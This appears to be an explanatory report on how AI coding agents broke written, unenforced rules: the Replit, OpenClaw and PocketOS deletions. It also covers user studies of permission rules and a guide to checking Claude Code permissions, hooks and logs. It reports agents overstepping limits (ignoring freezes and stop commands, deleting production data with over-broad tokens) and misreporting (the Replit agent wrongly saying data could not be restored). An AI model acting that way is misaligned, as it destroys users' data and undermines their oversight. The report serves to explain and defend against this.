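Some users learned that a rule was only advisory when an agent broke it and destroyed their data. Three such cases became widely known in 2025 and 2026. Each user had to work out which control was missing, and they came to different conclusions.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service whose agent builds and hosts apps from plain-language requests, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, spent about 100 hours building an app with it.

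According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's instruction file, `replit.md`, told the agent to show every proposed change and get explicit permission before making it. Lemkin also told it to observe a "code and action freeze". By SaaStr's own count, there were eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze.

It is hard to tell what Lemkin thought would happen if the agent ignored the freeze. He repeated the instruction eleven times, so he had probably seen it fail, but he may still have hoped that enough emphasis would make the agent obey. SaaStr does acknowledge that nobody there had suspected the app's preview and development versions shared a single database. At that time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, and the agent could write to it.

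The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, and no Replit setting enforced it. SaaStr calls enforcing a freeze "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". When users complained, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a new planning mode rather than pointing to an existing setting. Fortune described the freeze as "a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems", which could make it sound like a product feature.

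By 18 July the agent had deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. In screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This does not explain why the database appeared empty before the command ran.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and on 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. So besides ignoring a protection he had asked for, the agent had misinformed him about one he already had. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reported Masad's explanation that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation.

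Lemkin kept using Replit and tried another code freeze. On 20 July he wrote, "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in products like Replit, and said the agent had broken the new freeze within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). He later advised users to make sure they know which data an agent can touch, and told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim that data was gone.

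Replit's main change was to separate the development and production databases. Replit now states that its agent "is not able to modify the production database" and reads production data through a read-only copy. This rule is enforced, but the agent's work can still affect production. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database, such as a deleted table, to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

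It is less clear what replaced the code freeze. Replit introduced Plan mode in September 2025 (Replit, 2025), though SaaStr had already doubted that a planning mode would "truly enforce code freezes". In November 2026, Replit described planning differently on two pages of its documentation. On one, it described a Plan toggle for working "without modifying your project's code or data", with buttons for approving the finished plan. On the other, it described planning "without a separate mode" and advised users to ask the agent to "plan first and wait before implementing". A user who follows the second page is relying on the agent to obey a written instruction, as Lemkin did.

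### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, worked without problems on Summer Yue's test email inbox for weeks, then deleted messages from her real one. She had asked it to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to".

Yue had come to trust the agent after weeks of using it on the test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She works on AI alignment, so she may well have known that a chat message is not a technical control. Before the task, she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. That suggests she was trying to make the model more cautious, but it doesn't show that she thought anything besides the model would hold back the deletions. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

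She had asked the agent in writing to wait, but its mailbox access let it delete messages. No control blocked those deletions until she approved them.

The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued. HackerNoon reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. Unlike her messages, killing the processes didn't depend on the model obeying her, because it ended the software that was carrying out the model's requests.

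Yue blamed *compaction*, in which the harness summarises a long conversation. She wrote that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction" and that the agent "lost my original instruction". The same workflow had succeeded with a smaller inbox, which fits her explanation. But this is one user's diagnosis, and she did not present it as complete. In a reply quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she might have missed one of the "be proactive" instructions and hadn't figured that part out.

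Losing the first instruction also can't explain why the agent didn't follow the later ones. Those may have reached the model too late, or it may have received them in time and continued anyway. A log of the exact text the model received before the first deletion would show whether the original instruction was missing.

Restoring the instruction after each compaction might have prevented the deletions if compaction had removed it, but would have made no difference if the model still had the instruction and disobeyed it. An approval step outside the model would have covered both cases. It is unclear whether OpenClaw's developers changed anything in response.

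### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The agent had two sets of written rules, one in Cursor's system prompt and one in PocketOS's project rules. After wiping the company's database, it quoted some of them, including "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them, and an obscene instruction never to guess. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that Jer Crane, the founder, wrote, "Both safeguards failed simultaneously."

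Crane's wording suggests that he counted the two texts as two layers of protection, but the same model read both. Whatever leads a model to break one instruction may also lead it to break the other. If two independent checks each miss 5% of dangerous actions, only 0.25% get past both, but with two instructions to one model, the figure might still be nearly 5%.

The rest of the setup offered little protection. Techzine reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix this on its own with an API token, a key that lets software give commands to another service. PocketOS had intended the token for a limited function, but it gave broad powers over the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. Railway's interface deleted a whole storage volume, which also held the backups,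 in response to one call and without asking for confirmation.

The quoted rule about git doesn't cover what happened, because git manages versions of code and the agent sent its deletion request to a cloud provider. A control that enforced the rule exactly as written would have blocked a forced push but still allowed the database to be deleted. The rule against guessing does apply, but no permission setting can detect a guess.

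PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars. The most recent restore point was months old. HotHardware estimated the loss at three months of data, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from that period. Both are early reports, and PocketOS may have recovered more data later.

Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it developed ways to do so safely. He also said PocketOS had contacted lawyers, which gave the company an interest in how the public divided the blame. HotHardware and Techzine report Crane's account without a reply from Cursor or Railway, so it is unclear how either company responded.

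### The prompt or the credential?

In all three cases, the prompt was not enforced and the credential was too powerful. These are separate faults, and the table covers what would have happened if someone had fixed only one of them.

| Case | If a control had enforced the written rule | If the agent had had narrower access |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The database command would have waited for Lemkin's permission | The agent could not have deleted production data, but could still have changed code during the freeze |
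| OpenClaw | Each deletion would have waited for Yue's approval | With read-only access, the agent could have suggested deletions but not made them |
| PocketOS | The git rule would not have stopped the deletion, though a broader rule on destructive actions might have | A token limited to its intended function could not have deleted the volume |

Narrower access would have prevented the data loss in every case, including the one where the quoted rule was about something else. It also guards against actions that nobody thought to forbid, because an agent without a working key can't do anything that requires one. This supports Lemkin's advice to look first at what an agent can access.

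But narrower access doesn't enforce the written rule. Replit's separation of databases protects live records, but a developer who declares a freeze before a product launch also wants the code left unchanged. Someone who knows only that Replit fixed the problem could wrongly conclude that agents can no longer break a freeze.

Restricting access can also remove the function the user wanted. Yue meant to let the agent delete messages once she had approved its suggestions. With read-only access, she would have had to delete them herself or grant more access later. An approval prompt for each batch would have kept the function, but the protection would have depended on her paying attention to each prompt.

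A rule about content may be impossible to enforce by restricting an agent's credentials. An agent that drafts customer emails needs access to customers' details, and an instruction never to mention another customer's booking governs how it uses those details.

The two faults also need different repairs at PocketOS. A deny rule on destructive git commands would enforce part of what the agent quoted, but the Railway token would remain as dangerous as before. Replacing the token would protect the storage volume but would not protect the code from a forced push. Separate backups would not have prevented either action, but they would have made the deletion much less damaging.

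### Blocks that did not hold

Other users have had the opposite surprise when they switched on what looked like a control and the agent acted anyway. In *Agent does not respect Plan mode*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one participant reported seeing this a few times since the release of Agent 4, a later version of Replit's agent, while another said they had never seen Plan mode fail. The thread is evidence that users had this experience, but not of how often it happens or why.

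When an agent makes a change that a control seemed to forbid, the control may have covered less than its name suggested, it may have been only advisory, or a software fault may have disabled it. The user sees the same unwanted change in all three cases, but the vendor can repair only the software fault without changing what the control is meant to do.

In an older thread, *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a user asked Replit's agent whether Plan mode was guaranteed to prevent changes. The agent said no and described the protection as "human oversight, not technical restriction". The user concluded that the mode was too dangerous to use.

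That answer may have been correct, but the agent had not tested it. The agent relied on the documentation, which it said contained no guarantee, and on the claim that planning was free. Replit now charges for all work in Plan mode, so the second reason no longer holds, if it ever did. The user had good reason to be cautious but still didn't know whether anything would block a change.

### Complaints on Cursor's forum

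Most broken rules never reach the news, but forum posts give some idea of them. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) analysed 14,714 user posts from Cursor's public forum, written between August 2023 and November 2025. The researchers read 1,000 posts to develop their categories, then had a language model, GPT-5 mini, sort the rest and label each post as positive, neutral or negative.

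| Subject of the posts | Number | Share of all posts | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reliability, including loops, poor instruction following and unfinished tasks | 395 | 2.7% | 81% |
| Sandboxing, command lists and security boundaries | 120 | 0.8% | 66% |
| All subjects | 14,714 | 100% | 44.7% |

Users who wrote about either subject were much less happy than forum users in general. The second row includes worries about agents getting around the sandbox and requests for ways to prevent destructive commands, so some of these users had probably seen a configured limit fail. Others may have been complaining that a limit blocked too much, and the published figures don't separate the two groups.

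The 395 figure is also not a count of broken instructions, because that row includes agents stuck in a loop even if they broke no rule. A complaint about an ignored Cursor rule could instead have been placed in a much larger category, which covers context, indexing, documentation, rules and chat history and accounts for 13.2% of the posts.

Billing, pricing and payments drew 1,140 posts, more than twice as many as the two subjects in the table combined. That could mean agents rarely crossed users' boundaries in a way that mattered. It could also mean users notice an unexpected charge more easily than an unauthorised edit, since the charge appears on a bill.

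The labels are also imperfect. Xue and colleagues checked 1,000 of the sentiment labels by hand and agreed with 81%. People tend to visit a support forum because something has gone wrong, and companies with strict controls may report failures to Cursor privately. The study can therefore show what forum users complained about, but not what share of Cursor users had an agent break a rule.

### What a publicised incident can teach

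The evidence for all three well-known cases comes mainly from the affected user's posts and the agent's unreliable account of what it did. Further coverage adds few independent witnesses. For example, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* collects five press reports on the Replit deletion and uses the word "reportedly" in its summary. The five reports draw on the same posts and screenshots, so they don't independently confirm the story.

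Details also change as the stories spread. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that Yue's agent tried to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), in a summary marked as AI-generated, reports that it deleted hundreds. Many headlines about Replit described the loss of a company's live database. According to heise online, Lemkin said the data was real but the app was a demo.

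It is even harder to know what users believed beforehand, because they described their beliefs after the damage. Crane called the written rules "safeguards" once they had failed. If someone had asked him the day before whether Cursor would block a call to Railway, he might have said no, or might never have considered it. We can't tell from his later post whether he wrongly believed the rules were enforced or hadn't noticed the risk.

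Three cases also can't show how often such losses happen. There may have been millions of uneventful sessions, or thousands of similar deletions that nobody publicised. A dramatic loss is far more likely to attract attention than a file reformatted against instructions. An alignment director who loses her email to an AI agent is also more newsworthy than an accountant who does.

Incident reports rarely show controls that worked. If PocketOS had given the agent a token that couldn't delete volumes, Railway would have returned an error and Crane would have had no incident to post about. Because the reports mostly describe setups where a control was missing, readers can't use them to compare how well different controls perform.

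Incident reports also go out of date when vendors change their products. Lemkin's story is still a good warning about freezes that consist only of instructions, but a reader today could wrongly think that Replit's agent still has direct write access to the production database.

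## Do people get a firmer boundary when they set permission rules themselves?

Lemkin, Yue and Crane all relied on written limits that nothing enforced. Users can avoid that by setting enforced rules in a permission screen, but these screens often include a middle option, "ask", which doesn't forbid anything by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how much protection people without software backgrounds get from rules they set themselves.

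### One simulated day, supervised in three ways

Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. The analysis covered 113 people. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day, in which it sorted an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

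The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval.** 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- **Automated review.** A model had judged each action before the study began. It let eight run and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Self-set rules.** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, all of them necessary, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

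The experiment's automated reviewer was weaker than the one in Claude Code because it could refer an action to the user but could not block it. Every refusal in that group therefore came from a person, so the experiment doesn't show how rules that users set themselves compare with a reviewer that can refuse.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Self-set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
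| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. In Yan's adjusted comparison, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). These differences amount to about 1.4 and 1.0 extra unrequested actions per person, respectively. After correction for multiple comparisons, the first difference remained statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance. Nearly all the necessary work got done in every group.

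Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but the rules accounted for only 2.1 of the 7.1 prompts saved. The other five were for actions that no rule covered. Participants still answered an average of 10.9 prompts for the 13 actions that the rules did cover. The time saved compared with per-action approval was too uncertain to count as a real saving, though Yan expects it to grow over longer use because people set the rules only once.

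### What an "ask" rule enforces

The 35 people set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

An "ask" rule is enforced, but it reliably ensures only that the user is prompted before the action runs. The user decides at that point, and the action runs if they say yes.

In the afternoon of the simulated day, for example, the assistant tried to permanently delete an old work timesheet without being asked. The outcome depended on the participant's rule about deletion. Yan reports the figures for "ask", and the other two can be calculated from the totals for all the rules.

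| Rule about deletion | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deleted the timesheet without a prompt | Deleted for all 5 people with this rule |
| Ask | Held the deletion and showed a prompt | 17 of 29 people approved it and 12 refused |
| Never | Blocked the deletion without a prompt | Kept for the 1 person with this rule |

The assistant deleted the timesheet for 22 of the 35 people. A "never" rule would have prevented this every time, but it would also have stopped the assistant from deleting a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary, which the day's goals required. Someone who wanted junk removed and records kept therefore had good reason to choose "ask". Whether they kept the timesheet then depended on whether they noticed, when prompted, that it wasn't junk.

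The other overreach actions followed the same pattern. Seven actions for each of 35 people gave 245 chances to go beyond the task. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules produced 199 prompts, of which participants approved 133. So participants explicitly approved 133 (89.9%) of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

The weaker protection comes from how people answered the prompts, not from their "allow" and "never" rules. A calculation from Yan's counts shows that if this group had answered its prompts as the per-action group answered prompts for the same actions, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly as much as the per-action group did.

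This also affects commercial agents. Michael and Roesner examined five and found that fixed, predictable enforcement often meant asking the user, and that the only alternative to constant requests was review by a model.

Even a "never" rule may be less firm in a real product than in the experiment, because software has to work out whether a tool deletes things or spends money. In the experiment, Yan assigned every scripted action to a category by hand. Yan also built a working version, in which Claude Sonnet 5 sorts tools by their names, descriptions and inputs, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% that they shouldn't have. Yan concludes that the sorting is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

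### Why people avoided "never"

One explanation is that the categories were too broad for a single "allow" or "never" to represent what people wanted. Before the task, participants judged two examples from each category, such as deleting obvious junk and deleting an old record. Those who later set rules gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and they set "ask" rules in 53 of those.

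That can't be the whole explanation. Both private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Yet 23 people chose "ask" for private data, 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". They didn't know which actions were coming, though, and may have chosen "ask" so they could approve a useful request.

Leaving the decision open also let people depart from their earlier answers. In 56 cases, people were prompted to approve an overreach action after answering "never" to the matching example before the task. They approved it in 24. Some may have sensibly reconsidered when they saw the details, and others may have clicked through. Yan's data don't show which happened in each case.

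### Why did they approve more often?

People who set their own rules had the highest approval rate of the three groups for all seven overreaching actions, which is harder to explain. For example, 17 of the 23 people in this group who got a prompt about reading private messages approved it, compared with 12 of 34 under per-action approval.

The wording of the prompts alone can't explain this difference, because all three groups saw the same descriptions, but it may have raised approvals in all of them. The prompts included the data, recipient or amount involved, but didn't include the fact that the user had never requested the action. At least 84% of each group approved "Call the airport to confirm your flight", which sounds like part of arranging a trip.

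The scripted setting has a similar limitation. Nobody lost a real timesheet or paid for a real lounge pass, so people may have approved things they would refuse at home, which makes the approval rates poor estimates of everyday behaviour. But everyone had the same script, so it would explain the gap only if setting rules first changed how seriously people took it.

The five actions outside the categories were all necessary, so they didn't directly add to the overreach that ran, but they did change the mix of prompts. Overreach made up 39% of prompts under per-action approval, 52% with self-set rules and 70% under automated review. The automated-review group didn't approve the most, which suggests that a larger share of doubtful requests didn't make people more permissive.

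Selection could also have inflated the 66.8% approval rate. People who set "never" got no prompts in that category, so those who did get prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. Selection can't explain the difference in blocked overreach, because that figure covers everyone in the group and includes automatic blocks.

Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more for the self-set group alone. The later recruitment did not create the gap between self-set rules and per-action approval. That gap was 25.0 points in the original random sample, although only 16 people in that sample had set their own rules.

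The experiment can't separate the effects of the remaining differences between the groups. Only one group thought about categories in advance, chose rules and then saw prompts triggered by those rules. People who picked "ask me first" may have felt that they had already done the careful part. Yan doesn't offer this explanation and treats the study as a comparison of three complete designs, not a test of the effect of choosing rules oneself. A follow-up could give some people ready-made "ask" rules and let others choose the same rules themselves, then compare their answers to identical prompts.

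### Narrower choices and visible mistakes

People may commit more readily when a choice concerns one piece of data instead of a whole category. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 203 online participants train an imaginary personal assistant. Twenty of the questions asked whether the assistant could share particular data to complete a request. Participants could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time, or never share. If they chose either "this time" answer, the assistant would ask again.

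For data that the task needed, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7% of the time, so nearly 45% of their answers settled future requests, compared with 18.6% of the rules in Yan's experiment. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result fits Yan's suggestion that more specific rules might make deciding in advance easier.

In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. Participants were less willing to grant lasting access in these questions. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and the share who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%. The first change is weaker evidence because participants had fewer of these questions in which to choose either option, which should have raised both shares. The increased use of "never share" is more convincing because it happened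 despite those fewer chances.

The mistake made participants cautious only when they noticed it. When they wrongly believed that unneeded data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time, and about 30% of their answers were "always share". When they recognised that it was unnecessary, they refused 62.5% of the time, mostly with "never". Wu and colleagues also asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned on every permission question that the assistant might collect too much, so people may be less alert in ordinary use.

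A standing answer is therefore firmer than "ask", but it can also make an error permanent. If someone grants "always share" because they misjudge what a task needs, later requests for that data won't trigger a prompt that might reveal the mistake.

### Did people know what they had set?

Yan did not ask participants to distinguish enforced from advisory rules, and the software applied every rule in the experiment. In the closest questions, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt in control and that they clearly understood what each decision allowed or denied. Neither rating differed reliably between self-set rules and the other two arrangements. Participants reported high control in every group, including the one where the most overreach got through.

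These ratings don't show whether anyone understood correctly. Someone who wrongly believed that "ask" would filter out dubious actions could also have agreed that they understood their decisions.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension more directly in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In the study's main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an innocent name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

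With a conventional prompt, participants scored 57.1% on comprehension and approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. With a prompt that repeated the user's restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, they scored 81.7% and approved 24.2%. They also refused legitimate requests slightly more often, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

Most of that improvement came from simply having the information. A plain chronological log with the same facts gave 76.7% comprehension and 32.5% unsafe approvals, and with only 20 people per prompt design, the remaining differences could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and half the requests in the study were unsafe, a share real users would rarely face. The results still suggest that a prompt's contents can change how people respond when an "ask" rule leaves the decision to them.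 The study measured whether participants understood a pending action, and they didn't have to judge whether anything enforced the user's restriction.

Yan excluded developers, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed to do. These answers were also self-assessments, and almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

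Among the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred a prompt each time, while 33.6% said they became less careful with requests over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference. This is a problem for Yan's idea that software could learn from a user's answers under "ask" and suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. The user would have to confirm the rule, but someone tired of prompts might also do that without much thought.

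In the survey, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of administrator access. They may not keep to those limits at a permission prompt, since Yan's participants often approved something they had earlier answered with "never".

Even a refusal may restrict the agent less than the user intends. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits those refusals were meant to set. The agent may have found a harmless alternative. But a user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may want it to leave the passwords alone altogether, and refusing one call does not ensure that.

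## How can users check which rules are in force?

The practitioner who refused several of Codex's requests couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour whether those refusals still limited it. Checking the rules directly gives better evidence. The configuration shows which rules the harness has accepted, a harmless test shows whether a control stops one particular action under current conditions, and the record of past decisions shows how the harness handled the agent's actual calls. One check can miss a fault that another would catch. For example, a hook can appear in the configuration but never run.

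### Inspecting the configuration

Anthropic's *Debug your configuration* lists commands for inspecting a Claude Code setup. These are the most relevant to rules.

| Command | What it shows | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `/context` | Everything in the model's context, including instruction files | The model received the file |
| `/permissions` | The permission rules and the settings file each one came from | Claude Code has accepted the rule |
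| `/hooks` | The hooks registered for this session | Claude Code will run the hook if its event and filter match |
| `/status` | The settings sources in use, including any that an organisation manages | Whose settings affect the session |
| `claude doctor` | Invalid settings, without starting a session | Claude Code has rejected an entry |

If CLAUDE.md appears in the `/context` list, the model has received its instructions, such as "never run npm publish". The list doesn't show whether anything enforces them. According to Anthropic, if Claude has the file but doesn't follow an instruction, the wording is the likely cause. Clearer wording may well help with a style rule, but the instruction about publishing would still be advisory.

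The rules Claude Code loads can vary within one session. It loads a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder only when Claude reads another file there. Two of its built-in helper agents, Explore and Plan, start without CLAUDE.md, so a rule loaded in the main conversation may not reach the model doing the work.

`/permissions` is the quickest way for the newcomer who found two "never" rules in CLAUDE.md to find out whether a deny rule supports either of them. If the deny rule came from `.claude/settings.local.json`, the newcomer's colleagues probably don't have it. When auto mode is available, a separate tab lists the classifier's rules.

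Claude Code reports some of the rules it can't use. When an interactive session starts, a dialog lists invalid settings. For example, if a rule in a settings file names an external tool and adds a condition in parentheses, Claude Code skips it and lists it in that dialog and in the output of `claude doctor`. A team that runs Claude Code only from scripts won't see the dialog, so it needs to run `claude doctor` to find skipped rules.

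A warning appears at startup if a deny or ask rule names a tool that doesn't exist. For example, the transcript labels one tool "Stop Task", but its real name is `TaskStop`, so a deny rule for "Stop Task" matches nothing. The check skips names that contain an underscore. External tool names all begin with `mcp__`, so a typo in a rule for one of them produces no warning.

One mistake in a hook can also switch off others. Anthropic warns that if a hook that runs before tool calls has a list as its filter instead of a single string, none of the other hooks in that file load. A project could lose its protection for `.env` because of an error in an unrelated hook. Claude Code reports this error as an invalid setting. It doesn't report a misspelled tool name in the filter, so the hook appears under `/hooks` but never runs.

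Which rules are in force also depends on where the user starts Claude Code. It reads the shared `.claude/settings.json`, including any hooks in it, only from the folder where the session starts. A developer who starts in `packages/api` may therefore work without the deny rules and hooks set in the project's top folder. Users have to check the rules in the folder where the agent will work.

Claude Code's commands don't work in Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI or VS Code, but users of those tools also need to know which instruction files the model received, which rules the harness accepted, where those rules came from and which entries it rejected. Codex users also have to check whether they have trusted each hook.

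### Testing five rules on a copy

Suppose a developer wants to know which of the five rules in a project's CLAUDE.md are enforced. They make a disposable copy of the project without real passwords, keys or a registry login. In the copy, they mark the package as private so that npm would refuse to upload it, and point `git push` at an empty repository on the same computer.

The copy needs the same settings as the original, but a fresh clone usually lacks `.claude/settings.local.json`, and a rule with an absolute path still refers to the original project. The developer then starts Claude Code in the copy's top folder.

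| Rule in CLAUDE.md | Control that should apply | Harmless test | Expected result | What a pass leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never run npm publish" | Deny rule `Bash(npm publish *)` | In Manual mode, ask for `npm publish --dry-run`, which uploads nothing | A "Permission to use…" denial, with no prompt | Whether the rule covers every way of publishing |
| "Never edit .env" | Anthropic's sample hook for protected files | Ask Claude to add a comment to a `.env` file with made-up values | "Blocked:" with the file's path and the pattern `.env` | Whether a shell command could change the file |
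| "Ask before pushing" | Ask rule `Bash(git push *)` | In auto mode, ask for a push to the empty repository, then answer "No" | An approval prompt | Whether the person at the prompt would refuse an unwanted push |
| "Commands must not write outside the project" | Sandbox | Ask for a shell command that creates an empty file in the folder above | An operating-system error, such as "Operation not permitted", and no new file | Whether Claude's file tools, which run outside the sandbox, have the same limit |
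| "Never put customer secrets in logs" | No built-in control | Ask for a line of code that logs a made-up token | An ordinary edit, with no message about secrets | If the model declines, whether it would decline next time |

A command can fail for reasons other than a deny rule, so the message matters as much as the outcome. In the publishing test, an approval prompt means no deny rule matched the command. An npm error about a private package means the command ran and only npm refused it. If the developer repeats the test in auto mode and gets "denied by auto mode", the classifier stopped the command, not the deny rule.

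The pushing rule has to be tested in auto mode because a push in Manual mode would trigger an approval prompt with or without the rule. In the sandbox test, Claude may respond to the error by asking to run the command outside the sandbox. The developer should refuse, since approving would remove the control being tested.

The model could also spoil a test by following CLAUDE.md. If it declines to run `npm publish --dry-run`, Claude Code has no call to block. The developer can avoid this by starting Claude Code with `--safe-mode`, which leaves out CLAUDE.md but keeps permissions working normally. Safe mode also turns off the project's hooks, so it doesn't suit the `.env` test, where the developer can instead delete the line from the copy's CLAUDE.md.

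For hooks, Anthropic describes a simpler preliminary test, in which the developer passes a sample tool call to the script by hand and checks that the script returns exit code 2 for a forbidden edit. This tests the script's logic but not whether Claude Code runs the script, so the developer still needs the live test. When a hook doesn't block an edit, Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation, just as it would if the hook had never run. The debug log shows which of these happened.

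Testing a permitted action as well helps, because a control that blocks everything would pass all the tests above. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a hook that blocked a harmless documentation edit because the text quoted a forbidden command. In this project, the developer could check that `npm test` still runs and that Claude can edit an ordinary source file.

Each test result applies only under the conditions tested. In dontAsk mode, for example, an ask rule causes a denial instead of a prompt. If a developer has an ask rule for the whole `Bash` tool and later turns on the sandbox, most sandboxed commands run without that prompt by default, but an ask rule for a specific command, such as `git push`, still applies.

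Updates are another reason to repeat the tests. Before Claude Code version 2.1.191, a hook with the filter `"Edit,Write"` matched no tool, whereas later versions run it for both. Two colleagues with identical settings could therefore get different results. The developer should record the version, permission mode and date with each result.

Anthropic also provides a sample hook that logs the time and location of each settings change another program makes during a session. A new entry is a good reason to run the tests again.

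### Reading past decisions

Claude Code can export records of its activity through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software monitoring, if a user or organisation turns this on. Anthropic documents an event for each permission decision. The event contains the decision ("accept" or "reject") and its source, which is one of the following.

| Source in the record | Who or what settled the call in an interactive session |
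|---|---|
| `hook` | A hook |
| `user_temporary` | A person who approved it once, or approved similar file access for the session |
| `user_permanent` | A person who chose "don't ask again" |
| `user_reject` | A person who answered "No" |
| `user_abort` | A person who dismissed the prompt without answering |
| `config` | Among other things, a permission rule, the permission mode, an earlier approval for the session or a tool's built-in status as safe |

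The last category, `config`, is the least helpful. It covers both a deny rule against publishing and the blanket refusals of dontAsk mode, and the event doesn't identify which one matched. Claude Code also uses `config` when the permission request itself fails.

Decisions by the automated reviewer also have `config` as their source. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork marks them in its records with an extra field, `classifier_verdict`. Its value is "allow" or "block" if the reviewer reached a decision, "no_verdict" if its check produced nothing usable, and "unavailable" if the check couldn't run or finish. Cowork denies the call in the last two cases, so some denials in auto mode result from technical failures rather than from a decision that the action was dangerous. Some auto mode calls lack this field, so its absence doesn't prove that a permission rule decided the call.

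The same source can also mean different things in different types of session. In scripted runs, a call that matches a deny rule in the user's personal settings appears as `user_reject`, even though nobody was there to refuse it. An auditor who took that label literally would think a person had rejected the call.

By default, the record of a rejected shell call omits the command, so it doesn't show whether the agent tried to publish or to delete a folder. To record the command, an administrator has to turn on the collection of tool details. Other events record which hooks were registered when a session started, changes of permission mode, and how many hooks blocked an action or failed without blocking it. The count of failures may be the most useful entry in the log, because each failure is a control that didn't work when Claude Code tried to run it. Cline, another coding agent, documents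 events for finding and running hooks, and like Claude Code it records them only when OpenTelemetry is turned on.

When tracing is on, Claude Code also records how long each call waited for a permission decision, according to Anthropic. A team could look for approvals that took under a second, which would suggest that the person didn't read the command.

Individual developers can search Claude Code's transcripts for `npm publish` without a monitoring system. Anthropic notes that Claude Code writes these transcripts to disk in plain text, with file contents and command output, so they may contain secrets.

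### Why a log without denials proves little

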